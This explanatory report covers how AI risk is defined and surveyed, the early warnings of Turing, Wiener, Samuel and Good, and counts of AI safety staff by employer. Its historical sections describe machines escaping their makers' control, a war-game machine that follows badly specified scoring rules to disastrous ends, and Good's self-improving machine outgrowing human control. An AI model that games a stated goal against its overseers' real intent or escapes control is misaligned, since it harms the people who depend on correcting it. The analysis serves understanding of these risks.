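# Where AI risk researchers work and how views on AI risk differ between experts, technology leaders and the public

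## What counts as AI risk research and how opinion surveys work

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People might misuse a system, for example to commit fraud or design weapons. A system might also fail or escape its operators' control, or harm might come from slower changes such as the loss of jobs to automation. Researchers at universities, companies, nonprofit organisations and government bodies study these risks, but they are a small share of the people who work on AI. Pollsters and academics have surveyed AI researchers, technology executives, forecasters and the general public about AI risk, and the answers vary a good deal with the group and the exact question.

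### What the term covers

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, searched the literature for existing classifications of AI risk, kept 74 documents and extracted 1,725 entries from them. They adapted a loose definition from the Society for Risk Analysis, "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI, and sorted most of the entries into seven domains: discrimination and toxic content; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious use; unhealthy dependence on AI; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and failures of the AI systems themselves, including systems pursuing their own goals against human ones. They divided these domains into 24 subdomains, and the average document covered 8 of them. Two people writing about "AI risk" may therefore have very little subject matter in common. Narrower terms also vary in meaning.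 Slattery and colleagues point out that one author uses "privacy" to mean that a model doesn't leak personal details from its training data, while another uses it to mean freedom from government surveillance.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, divides risks more coarsely into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. Malfunctions include everyday unreliability, like invented facts or faulty code, but also loss of control, meaning that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2026 edition leaves aside. Research on biased hiring software, for example, therefore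 falls within the 2025 edition's scope of "AI safety" but mostly outside the 2026 edition's.

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Survey questions usually measure one of these, or a feeling that mixes the two. For example, someone can put the chance of human extinction at 1% and still worry about it every day, or regard job losses as nearly certain and not mind much.

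Existential risk is the most severe kind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically" curtail its potential. Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover. The definition also includes futures in which everybody survives but humanity has permanently lost its potential. A question about extinction is therefore narrower than a question about existential risk, and the same person could consistently answer 3% to the first and 10% to the second.

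### Who the "experts" are

An AI risk researcher is someone whose work is mainly about understanding or reducing serious harm from advanced AI. Some do technical work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes examples of this work, including evaluating systems, assessing the risk of losing control of them, specifying what a system is for, and verifying that it works as specified. Others work on policy, which means laws, treaties and the rules that companies set themselves. The boundary of technical risk research is unclear. Many engineers check that software meets its specification without thinking of themselves as risk researchers, so anyone compiling a headcount has to decide whether to include each such team.

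"AI researcher" is a much wider term that covers anyone who works or publishes on any kind of AI, from speech recognition to robot navigation. Most AI researchers are not AI risk researchers, but reports about what "experts" think often group the two together. AI researchers know how the systems work and how fast they have improved. This knowledge doesn't automatically make them good judges of wars, labour markets or extinction. AI risk researchers have spent longer on those questions, but people who think the danger is remote seldom choose to work in their field.

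Technology leaders are the founders, chief executives and senior managers of technology companies. They see unreleased products and internal test results, but they also have products to sell. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. Researchers recruit them for that record, whether or not the forecasters know anything about AI. The record comes mostly from questions that were settled within months or a few years, so it is hard to tell how accurate superforecasters would be on a question about the year 2100.

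People can belong to several of these groups. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, spent decades as a leading AI researcher before he turned to risk, and Dario Amodei did AI research before he became chief executive of Anthropic. A survey of people who publish AI papers will also reach some risk researchers and company founders.

### Employers and full-time equivalents

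Official statistics on research staff group employers into four sectors, which OECD's *Research and Development Statistics* (2022) lists as business enterprise, government, higher education and private nonprofit. These sectors also work well enough for AI risk research. The most important companies are the frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The government sector includes AI safety institutes, state bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The UK has renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Universities house research centres such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Nonprofits range from technical groups like METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own, to campaign groups.

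A researcher can belong to more than one type of organisation. *The AI Risk Repository* lists its co-author Risto Uuk under both the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit) and KU Leuven (a university). If both organisations report their staff as a simple headcount, he is counted twice.

The usual remedy is to count full-time equivalents, or FTEs. UNESCO's *Goal 9*, a guide to one of the United Nations' development indicators, takes its definition from the Frascati Manual, the OECD's handbook on research statistics. A person's FTE is the hours they actually spend on research in a period, usually a year, divided by the hours a person conventionally works in that period. If a professor spends two days out of five on AI risk (0.4), two doctoral students spend all their time on it (2.0) and an engineer spends one day a week on it (0.2), those four people count as 2.6 FTEs.

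Full-time equivalents (FTEs) measure effort better than headcounts do, but only if the hours worked are known. Statistical offices collect the hours by questionnaire, while anyone estimating FTEs from outside, for example from an organisation's staff page, has to guess them. The Frascati definition limits researchers to professionals who create new knowledge, and OECD figures count technicians and other support staff separately, so an AI risk organisation's total staff is not the same as its number of researchers.

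### From a list of names to a percentage

A survey begins with a population, the group whose opinion the organisers want to know, and a sampling frame, the list from which they choose people to invite. For a national poll, the frame may be a register of voters. For AI researchers, it may be everyone who published at certain conferences. A frame of conference authors leaves out engineers at companies that publish little, so they cannot be invited. Survey statisticians call this coverage error. In *Reassessing Survey Methods* (2023), the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) treats it as one of four major sources of error, along with sampling, nonresponse and measurement. Measurement error arises when a question's wording pushes people towards an answer, or when people understand the question differently.

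The organisers then invite either everyone on the list or a random sample. The response rate is the share of invited people who answer, and in telephone polling it has fallen sharply. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) cites a fall from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2016 for the kind of poll the Pew Research Center commissions. Its worked example is a *New York Times*/Siena College election poll from the summer of 2024, in which callers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and got 1,532 respondents, a response rate of about 1.4%.

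Pollsters then weight the responses so that the sample matches the population. If people under 30 make up 20% of a country's adults but only 10% of respondents, the pollster counts each young respondent twice and each older one about 0.89 times. Many polls now skip random sampling and question volunteers from opt-in online panels. These polls rely almost entirely on weighting to make the sample resemble the country.

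### The margin of error

Suppose that the frame is complete, the draw is random and everyone answers. The result will still differ a little from the truth, because another random draw would have picked other people. The margin of error measures this and only this. For a simple random sample, in which every member of the population has the same chance of selection, it is approximately

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

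where *p* is the share of respondents who gave a certain answer and *n* is the number of respondents. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of a single yes-or-no answer. Averaging *n* independent answers divides the variance by *n*, and the square root turns it back into percentage terms as the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a sample's result and the truth. Allowing 1.96 standard errors on each side captures the truth in about 95 samples out of 100.

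For 2,545 respondents and an even split, *p* = 0.5, so *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25. Dividing by 2,545 gives about 0.000098, whose square root is about 0.0099. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives about 0.019, or a margin of about 2 percentage points either way. A result of 50% is therefore compatible with a true value from about 48% to 52%.

AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) explains that pollsters generally quote the margin for 50% because the margin is widest for an even split. At *p* = 0.1, the same 2,545 people give a margin of 1.2 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many respondents. Subgroups have much wider margins than the full sample. In a poll of 1,000 adults with a margin of about 3 points, a subgroup of 200 has a margin of 6.9. The difference between two groups also has a wider margin than either result alone,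 since both results can be off. For independent samples, the margin on the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, which is about 3.7 points when comparing a random sample of 1,000 experts with one of 2,545 citizens.

Weighting usually widens the margin of error further. The simple formula gives 2.5 points for the 1,532 respondents of the *Times*/Siena poll, but the newspaper reported 2.8, probably because of weighting. The formula doesn't apply to opt-in panels because it assumes a random sample. Pollsters sometimes give polls from these panels a "credibility interval", which looks the same in print as a margin of error. AAPOR urges caution with these intervals because they depend on assumptions that may be hard to check.

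### The people who did not answer

The formula's two variables, *p* and *n*, both describe the people who answered. It doesn't account for how many people were invited or what everyone else thinks. A poll with 1,500 answers from 1,600 invitations has the same margin of error as one with 1,500 answers from 150,000 invitations if the answers split the same way.

An invented survey shows how much can go wrong. Say there are 10,000 AI researchers, of whom exactly half are worried about AI, and the organisers invite them all. Of the worried half, 20% answer; of the others, 10% do. That produces 1,000 worried respondents and 500 unworried ones, so the survey finds 67% worried, with a margin of 2.4 points by the formula. The truth is 50%, and the error is seven times the margin. With ten times as many researchers and the same behaviour, the margin would shrink to under a point and the error would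 still be 17 points. (Strictly, the margin is meaningless here anyway. The organisers invited the whole list, so there was no random draw for it to describe.)

Dominitz and Manski, drawing on a review of polling by Prosser and Mellon, explain that weighting can correct for some demographic groups answering less often than others. But if the people who answer differ from those who don't *within* the same group, weighting fails unless the pollster knows what drives nonresponse and how common it is in the population. The organisers of the invented survey could weight their answers by country or seniority, but they couldn't weight by worry without already knowing how many researchers are worried, which the survey was meant to find out.

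Dominitz and Manski also calculate how far off a result could be without assuming anything about the people who didn't respond. Let *r* be the response rate and *m* the share of respondents who say yes. The true share who would say yes lies between *m* × *r*, if every nonrespondent would say no, and *m* × *r* + (1 − *r*), if every nonrespondent would say yes. In the invented survey, where *r* is 0.15 and *m* is 0.67, the range is 10% to 95%. For the *Times*/Siena poll, their "total margin of error", which combines the worst possible nonresponse bias with sampling error, is about 49 points, so almost any result is possible.

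These limits are extreme, since hardly anyone believes that all nonrespondents hold the same view. A pollster who can defend some assumption about their views can narrow the range. A low response rate also doesn't prove that a survey is biased. Bias arises when people's opinions are linked to their willingness to answer, and without such a link, a 1% response rate only makes the sample smaller. The answers alone cannot show whether there is a link. With AI risk, it could run in either direction. A researcher who worries about the subject may be eager to respond, while one who thinks it silly may delete the email or may welcome the chance to say so.

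### Median and mean

Many surveys on AI risk ask for a probability instead of a yes or no, so the organisers have to summarise a range of answers in one number. Suppose five people put the chance of some catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 17% and 50%. The median, the middle answer when they are listed in order, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by the number of people, is 75 ÷ 5 = 15%, and the 50% answer accounts for 10 of those 15 points. If that person had answered 90%, the mean would be 23% and the median would still be 5%.

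Whether the median or the mean is better depends on the purpose. The median describes the middle of the group and hardly moves when a few people give careless or extreme answers. The mean reflects how high the highest answers are, which is useful if the minority who gave them had good reasons and unhelpful if they answered without much thought. The median can also hide a deep split, since answers of 0%, 0%, 5%, 90% and 90% also have a median of 5%. Some organisers therefore add the share of respondents above a threshold; among the original five, two people, or 40%, gave more than 10%. Comparisons between groups need to use the same summary for each group. The mean of the original five answers is three times their median, so comparing one group's mean with another's median could show a large gap even if both groups gave the same answers.

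## Warnings by computing pioneers and the first opinion surveys, 1950 to 1973

The fear that people might lose control of their machines is older than the computer. The English novelist Samuel Butler wrote in an 1863 essay, *Darwin among the Machines*, that it was only a matter of time before machines would "hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", and he returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Between 1951 and 1965, three mathematicians who understood computers made new arguments for the idea, and an engineer at IBM published a reply to one of them. None of these four had a job studying the dangers of machines.

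### Turing's radio talk

Alan Turing, then at the University of Manchester, presented his argument on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester in which a panel debated a guest's talk. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) asked the audience to assume for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible, and to consider what would follow from building them. The machines would not die, and they could talk to each other to sharpen their wits. He concluded that at some stage people would have to expect the machines "to take control", as Butler had described in *Erewhon*.

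Turing's two reasons explain how machines might come to know more than people do. A human expert dies after a few decades and the next one has to learn the subject from the beginning, while a machine could keep everything it had learnt and pass it on. But these reasons don't explain why more capable machines would end up in charge. For that, Turing needed a further assumption, for example that the machines would have aims of their own or that people would gradually hand decisions over to them. He didn't supply one, and only pointed to Butler. He also gave no date or probability, and the whole argument depends on the assumption he asked his listeners to grant at the start.

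### Wiener on speed and purpose

Norbert Wiener, a mathematics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave a much fuller argument nine years later. He was known for *Cybernetics*, his book on control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a *Science* article based on a December 1959 lecture, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many people concluded from this belief that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

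Wiener's counterexample was a program at IBM that played checkers. The simplest game programs score each possible move using fixed weights for things like the number of pieces gained and the freedom to move, then play the move with the highest score. A learning program also reviews its past games from time to time to work out which weights would have best fitted the games that were won. For example, a program might give three points for each piece it is ahead and one point for each extra move available. If it keeps losing games in which it had more pieces but few available moves, it can lower the first weight and raise the second. According to Wiener, such programs could clearly beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, using tactics that nobody had foreseen. He concluded that they had escaped from the "completely effective control" of their makers.

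Wiener thought the danger came from the difference in speed between people and machines. He was willing to grant that people could understand any machine they built, given enough time. But they might need much longer to understand what it was doing than the machine needed to do it, and their criticism would then come too late to be useful. He said explicitly that this could happen even if the machine were no more intelligent than a person.

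An off switch only helps if somebody knows when to use it. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because the body sends no information about its position. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

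The factory also has the wrong goal, because its owner wanted profits and the program was told to make bottles. Wiener's most serious example of a wrong goal concerned nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, since humanity would probably not survive enough real nuclear wars to train it. If the game's scoring rules differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but sacrificed everything else, including national survival. He compared this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener wrote that people who start a machine they can't interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire".

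The argument applies when someone states the purpose badly, the machine acts faster than people can check it, and the results are hard to reverse. The bottle factory only weakly meets the last two conditions, because six months is a long time and an owner who walked past the warehouse would notice the bottles. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long article on artificial intelligence in the business magazine *Fortune*, Burck (1964) argued that a firm that leaves its judgement to a computer loses ground to smarter competitors. Managers therefore have good reason to keep watching. This is a reasonable reply to the bottle factory example, but not to the war machine, because nobody would get to learn from the first mistake.

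Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener wrote that complete intelligence and complete obedience "do not go together", and that a clever Greek slave must often have ruled his duller Roman master. As machines became more capable, he wrote, the dominance that Butler had foreseen was coming nearer. This argument is weaker than the one about purposes because it relies on the slave having wishes that conflict with his master's, whereas the bottle factory has no wishes and does exactly what its owner told it to do.

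Wiener gave no date for any of this. He expected the human brain to stay ahead at some level "for a long time at least", and left the technical forecasting to friends who thought a machine would play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years. (It took about 23.)

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program that Wiener used as evidence, replied in *Science* in September 1960, four months after Wiener's article. Samuel worked at IBM from 1949 to 1966, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*. He reasserted the belief that Wiener had attacked. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, either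 specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from the specified ones by rules the programmer also wrote. To think otherwise, Samuel said, one must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

In a 1962 paper that he later quoted in his talk *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (Samuel, 1983), Samuel suspected that the computers of the day could already outperform people in most mental work if somebody were clever enough to write the programs. Burck reports that Samuel also expected programs that would change their own rules, and even programs that would design a more powerful machine, but thought that people would first have to show the machine how to do each of these things. Samuel reasoned that people would understand more themselves by working out how, so their understanding would stay ahead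 of the machine's and they would remain in control.

Samuel's argument is a good answer to anyone who expects a computer to develop a desire for power. It also works against Wiener's comparison with slaves, which depends on the machine having wishes of its own. It is much less effective against the war game, in which a programmer writes the scoring rules, the machine follows them exactly, and all its intentions can be traced back to the programmer, as Samuel requires, yet the country is still destroyed. This can happen because of the subsidiary intentions, since a machine can correctly derive from its instructions a course of action that the programmer would have forbidden, had the programmer thought of it.

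Samuel "put in" everything that his checkers program did in the sense that he wrote the rules by which it learnt, but not in the sense that he knew in advance what it would do, because then it could not have surprised and beaten him. According to Burck, Samuel explained that he lost because the program, though it used no techniques unknown to people, had the memory, accuracy and speed to complete in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Wiener could have agreed with this explanation, because his own argument was about speed.

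Some of Samuel's colleagues would not have accepted the choice between magic and a mechanical human being either, because they believed that human beings are mechanical. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, two of the founders of AI research, held that people are no less determined than computers, with a program that their genes supply at birth.

Samuel's conclusion depended more on the claim that understanding must keep ahead of the machine, which has held up badly. The developers of today's AI models know a great deal about the training procedure and far less about what a particular model has learnt from it. Samuel acknowledged one possible exception, an artificial brain as complex as the human one, which might act independently of its makers. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

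Burck supported this with an estimate by others that a copy of the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents per neuron and 1 cent per connection. That total looks wrong, because Burck's own figures of 10 billion neurons with an average of 100 connections each give about $10.5 billion at those prices. Even his upper figure of 10,000 connections per neuron gives only about $1 trillion. The total reaches $1 quintillion only if every neuron is connected to every other.

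### How far apart they were

Samuel's view seems not to have depended on his employer, IBM, which sold computers and had little to gain from public alarm about them. He recalled that IBM didn't like its engineers spending company time on checkers, and that he did much of the work on his own, often between 11 at night and 7 in the morning on machines waiting for delivery tests. He still held his view in March 1981, fifteen years after leaving IBM for Stanford, when he sent a colleague draft comments on Wiener's work (Samuel, 1981). He described Wiener's later writing as showing an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and wrote that the fears had turned out to be "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good.

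Twenty years of harmless computers are evidence against some fears of machines in general, but poor evidence about machines that learn, because hardly any were in use. In 1983 Samuel complained, quoting the field's standard handbook, that learning was still "not noticeable in AI systems". He also admitted that he had been completely wrong to predict that computers would learn from experience and converse freely by 1984. So the situation Wiener had warned about had mostly not yet arisen when Samuel declared the warning mistaken.

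The same comments show that the two men had once agreed on the central point. Samuel approved of a 1952 paper by Wiener, which said that the dangers of machines came only from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form, not from any independent will. Samuel thought this was still correct in 1981. A badly stated purpose seems to be a clear example of such a shortcoming. Wiener never entirely gave up the earlier view. When an interviewer for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* asked him whether computers might get the upper hand, he said that there was definitely such a danger, and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness" about what people could leave to machines. He and Samuel both blamed people, but they disagreed about how likely people were to make the mistake and how bad it would be.

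Freethink's retrospective on Norbert Wiener, *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, describes newspaper coverage that presented him as a new and better-educated Samuel Butler.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The third mathematician was Irving John Good. He held research positions at Trinity College, Oxford, and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory when his paper came out, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. He had first presented the material in talks in California in October 1962 and at an engineering meeting in January 1963.

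In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better than any person at designing machines, and could design machines better than itself.
3. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
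4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good was in favour of building an ultra-intelligent machine. His opening sentence, quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." His remark about control is in a subordinate clause, which people sometimes leave out when they retell the argument. For instance, the quotation on the History of Information page stops just before the word "provided".

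Step 2 is open to question because the definition compares the machine with any single person, while building it would probably take a large team drawing on the work of thousands of others. A machine that is a better designer than anyone on the team might still be a worse designer than the whole team, and then it couldn't improve on what they had made. People might get around this by having many copies of the machine work together, but that is an extra assumption, and it depends on how much each copy costs.

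Step 3 holds only if the improvements don't shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine has a design ability of 100. If each generation is 10% better than the one before, ability more than doubles after eight redesigns and keeps growing without limit. But if the first redesign adds 10 points, the second 5, the third 2.5 and so on, ability never reaches 120. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises don't justify that certainty. They also don't cover how long each redesign takes. If each new machine needs a new factory, the explosion could take centuries.

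Good's condition about docility is nearly circular. People are supposed to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, but they can only trust its advice if it is already under control, or at least honest and willing to help. So somebody has to solve at least the first part of the problem without the machine, and Good didn't say how. In his passage about slaves, Wiener wrote that great intelligence and complete obedience were incompatible, which, if true, suggests that it can't be done.

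Samuel's principle, that people have to be smarter than a machine to make it smart, implies that nobody could build Good's first ultraintelligent machine. The principle seems too strong, because evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, and Samuel's own program became better than he was, though only at checkers. Good partly agreed with Samuel, since he thought that building the first machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought. Most of his paper is about this, and it develops a theory of how the brain stores memory and meaning, based on a modified version of the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of brain cells come to act together. Unlike Samuel, Good thought that machines would then do the designing and human understanding would no longer limit them.

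### Opinion in the 1960s and the first surveys

None of these warnings started a research programme. Wiener asked scientists to use their full imagination to examine where their new powers might lead, but he proposed no method or organisation for doing so. Good went on to his theory of memory. Institutes devoted to AI risk appeared only in the 2000s.

Specialists did discuss some narrower dangers. Burck describes an article in *Science* by David Johnson of the University of Washington and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist, who feared that people would use the computer to escape responsibility. They pointed out that when a program plots a new highway's route from physical measurements and gives a neat answer, officials may forget to ask whether the road will be ugly. They also worried that military systems would react too fast for the people nominally making the decisions. Burck replied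 that such warnings came from "supposition and extrapolation" and assumed that people would behave as foolishly as possible, though he granted that they had a valid point. He added that military and computer experts were already studying the problem of speed.

The same article is the nearest thing to a survey of expert opinion among these early texts. Burck wrote that the public feared computers would cause mass unemployment, would become intelligent enough to push people into an inferior role, and would be allowed to make moral and social decisions. He dismissed the first fear and devoted the article to the other two. He found that researchers disagreed "widely and acrimoniously" even about what they had achieved so far. Marvin Minsky of MIT believed that the coming era would "quite possibly be dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines" and that in thirty years computers would be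 smarter than people in many ways. Simon stood by his 1957 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was thirty years too early. Burck described Samuel as close to the centre of the field. Ulric Neisser, who had worked on pattern recognition at MIT, thought that computers were dangerous because they did not think like people. He said that they pursued one goal at a time, while a human decision-maker has many motives and can be expected to do the right thing in a situation that nobody planned for.

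Some of these disagreements are still familiar. People who knew computers equally well drew opposite conclusions about the danger, and high expectations of AI didn't always come with worry about it. Simon and Samuel both expected a great deal from computers, and Samuel thought Wiener's fears did harm. Opinions didn't divide neatly by employer either, since Simon and Minsky worked at universities, as Wiener did. But Burck's reporting can't show how common each opinion was, because he chose a handful of prominent men to quote, had no sampling frame and gave no counts.

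Surveys began in the same years. Robert Lee studied American attitudes to computers in 1963 and published the results in 1970. The American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) and *Time* magazine ran a survey in 1971. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published a poll of computer scientists in *Nature* in 1973, which reportedly included a question about a machine "takeover". Lee surveyed the public about ten years before Michie polled computer scientists, so a difference between their results could reflect the passage of time as easily as a disagreement between the two groups.

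## How many people work on AI risk and who employs them

The most detailed public count of people who work on AI risk is a blog post, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). It estimates that about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked in the field in September 2025, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, compared with 300 and 100 in 2022. No statistical office collects these figures and the frontier companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders have to compile any total one organisation at a time.

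### How McAleese counted

McAleese made a list of organisations using web searches, an AI research assistant and data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. For each organisation, he looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and recent research, then made what he called "an intuitive guess based on this information". For companies such as Google DeepMind, he also used their published research agendas and papers. He tried to include only teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of how a model works internally.

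McAleese counted 629 FTEs at the 69 organisations in his technical table. Three of those organisations, with 25 FTEs in total, closed or stopped technical work in 2024, which leaves 604. The total in an earlier version was 620, and that version listed one nonprofit, Apart Research, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. After a reader noticed, he replaced the two rows with one row of 30 FTEs. His non-technical table lists 45 organisations with 489 FTEs. In the text he later raised this to 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, but the published table doesn't include the four additions.

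Many of the FTE figures are guesses. Of the 25 technical rows with ten or more FTEs, 20 are multiples of five, whereas exact counts would give about five such rows. This doesn't affect the total much, since some guesses will be too high and others too low, but it matters more when a single row decides a sector's share, as it does for government.

Not all of the 489 non-technical FTEs are researchers. McAleese labels nine of the organisations "advocacy", with 79 FTEs between them, including 20 at the campaign group Pause AI. Another 15 are at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. In 2022 he defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and explicitly excluded problems like AI bias. But the 2025 table includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 FTEs each, which both work largely on harms that AI causes today.

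### How fast the field has grown

To estimate growth, McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical FTEs in each year from 2010 to 2025:

$$N(t) = N_{2010} \times (1+g)^{t-2010}$$

where *N*(*t*) is the number of FTEs in year *t* and *g* is the yearly growth rate. The best fit was *g* = 0.21, or 21% a year, which doubles the field about every 3.6 years. The number of organisations grew by 24% a year.

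Nobody recorded how many people these organisations employed in earlier years, so McAleese assumed that each one had its 2025 size from the year it started. His data therefore includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company began. A reader remembered at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

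In his 2022 post, McAleese had assumed instead that each organisation starts with one person and grows by equal steps to its current size. Ten of the organisations in the 2025 table existed in 2016. If they already had their full later sizes that year, they add up to 108 FTEs. With equal steps, DeepMind has about 13 people in 2016 instead of 30, the five groups that started that year have one each, and the total is about 34. Growth from 108 FTEs in 2016 to 604 in 2025 is 21% a year, the same as McAleese's fitted rate, while growth from 34 to 604 is 38% a year.

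The growth rate depends heavily on an assumption about years with no data. One reader compared the 21% with their own estimate of 30–40% a year for the people who make AI more capable, and suggested that safety research was growing more slowly, but that difference disappears under the equal-steps assumption.

The same calculation weakens an argument that the current total is far too low. Another reader noted that McAleese's figures for past years keep rising. In 2022 he thought that fewer than 50 people had done technical work in 2016, and by 2025 he thought it was more than 100. The reader argued that if he keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, he is probably missing many now, and the true total is perhaps 50–100% higher than his count, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. But the 2025 list gives only 34 for 2016 under the old assumption, so the new assumption explains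 most of that revision. The total may still be too low for other reasons.

The counts of 300 technical FTEs in 2022 and 604 in 2025 aren't directly comparable either, because the 2022 figure included about 80 people outside the listed organisations, many of them independent researchers, and the 2025 table has no row for such people. Better evidence of growth is that 243 of the 604, or 40%, work at organisations that started in 2023 or later. The largest of these are the UK's AI Security Institute (50), METR (31) and Goodfire (29), a company that builds interpretability tools. Some of their staff will have come from older groups on the same list. METR, for example, split off from the Alignment Research Center.

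McAleese found that a straight line fitted the number of people in non-technical work well, and described the growth as about 30% a year. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth falls as the total rises, and the 30% can only be an average. He also found more than 300 Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance", up from 45 in 2022. Researchers choose these tags themselves, so some of the increase probably comes from people relabelling work they were already doing.

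### Sorting the count by employer

McAleese sorted his technical organisations by research topic. The table below uses the names in his list to group the 66 active technical rows and the 45 non-technical rows by type of employer. It separates frontier companies from start-ups, which here means other businesses.

| Employer | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and independents | 264 (44%) | 331 (68%) | 595 (54%) |
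| Universities | 126 (21%) | 53 (11%) | 179 (16%) |
| Government | 51 (8%) | 85 (17%) | 136 (12%) |
| Frontier companies | 90 (15%) | 20 (4%) | 110 (10%) |
| Start-ups | 73 (12%) | 0 | 73 (7%) |
| All | 604 | 489 | 1,093 |

Of the 90 technical FTEs at frontier companies, 40 are at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Of the 51 technical FTEs in government, 50 are at the UK institute and one is at ARIA, a British research funding agency. The non-technical FTEs in government work at the EU AI Office (50), the UK institute (25) and its American counterpart (10).

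Several rows could go elsewhere:

- The AI Safety Student Team at Harvard and ACS, a research group at Charles University in Prague, have 5 FTEs each. They are among the nonprofits here because neither is an ordinary university department or professor's group. Moving both would raise the universities' technical share from 21% to 22.5%.
- Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex are also among the nonprofits, but MATS describes all three as "AI safety startups" in its advertisement *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. Moving their 29 FTEs would raise the start-ups' technical share to 17% and lower the nonprofits' to 39%.
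- MATS itself, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety have 48 FTEs between them. They mainly train researchers or give them somewhere to work, so it is debatable whether they belong in a count of research staff at all.
- The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (5) and the China AI Safety and Development Association (10) have state backing. If they count as government, its non-technical share rises from 17% to 20%.

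Some people may also be in the table twice. Jacob Steinhardt, for example, has a research group at Berkeley (9 FTEs) and runs the nonprofit Transluce (15).

Nonprofits would still be the largest sector if the Harvard and Prague groups were moved to universities, the three "startups" were moved to start-ups and the three support organisations were removed. They would have 177 technical FTEs, and universities would have 136. The bigger risk is that the table is missing more people in some sectors than in others.

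### Who is missing from the list

A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley objected that McAleese had really estimated the number of people who work at AI safety organisations. Many researchers do the same work in a department or company that isn't labelled "AI safety". McAleese agreed, and gave the example of someone who calls themselves a language-model researcher and splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods (ways of getting a model to do what people intend). That person would add perhaps 0.5 to a true full-time-equivalent count, but McAleese's estimate leaves them out.

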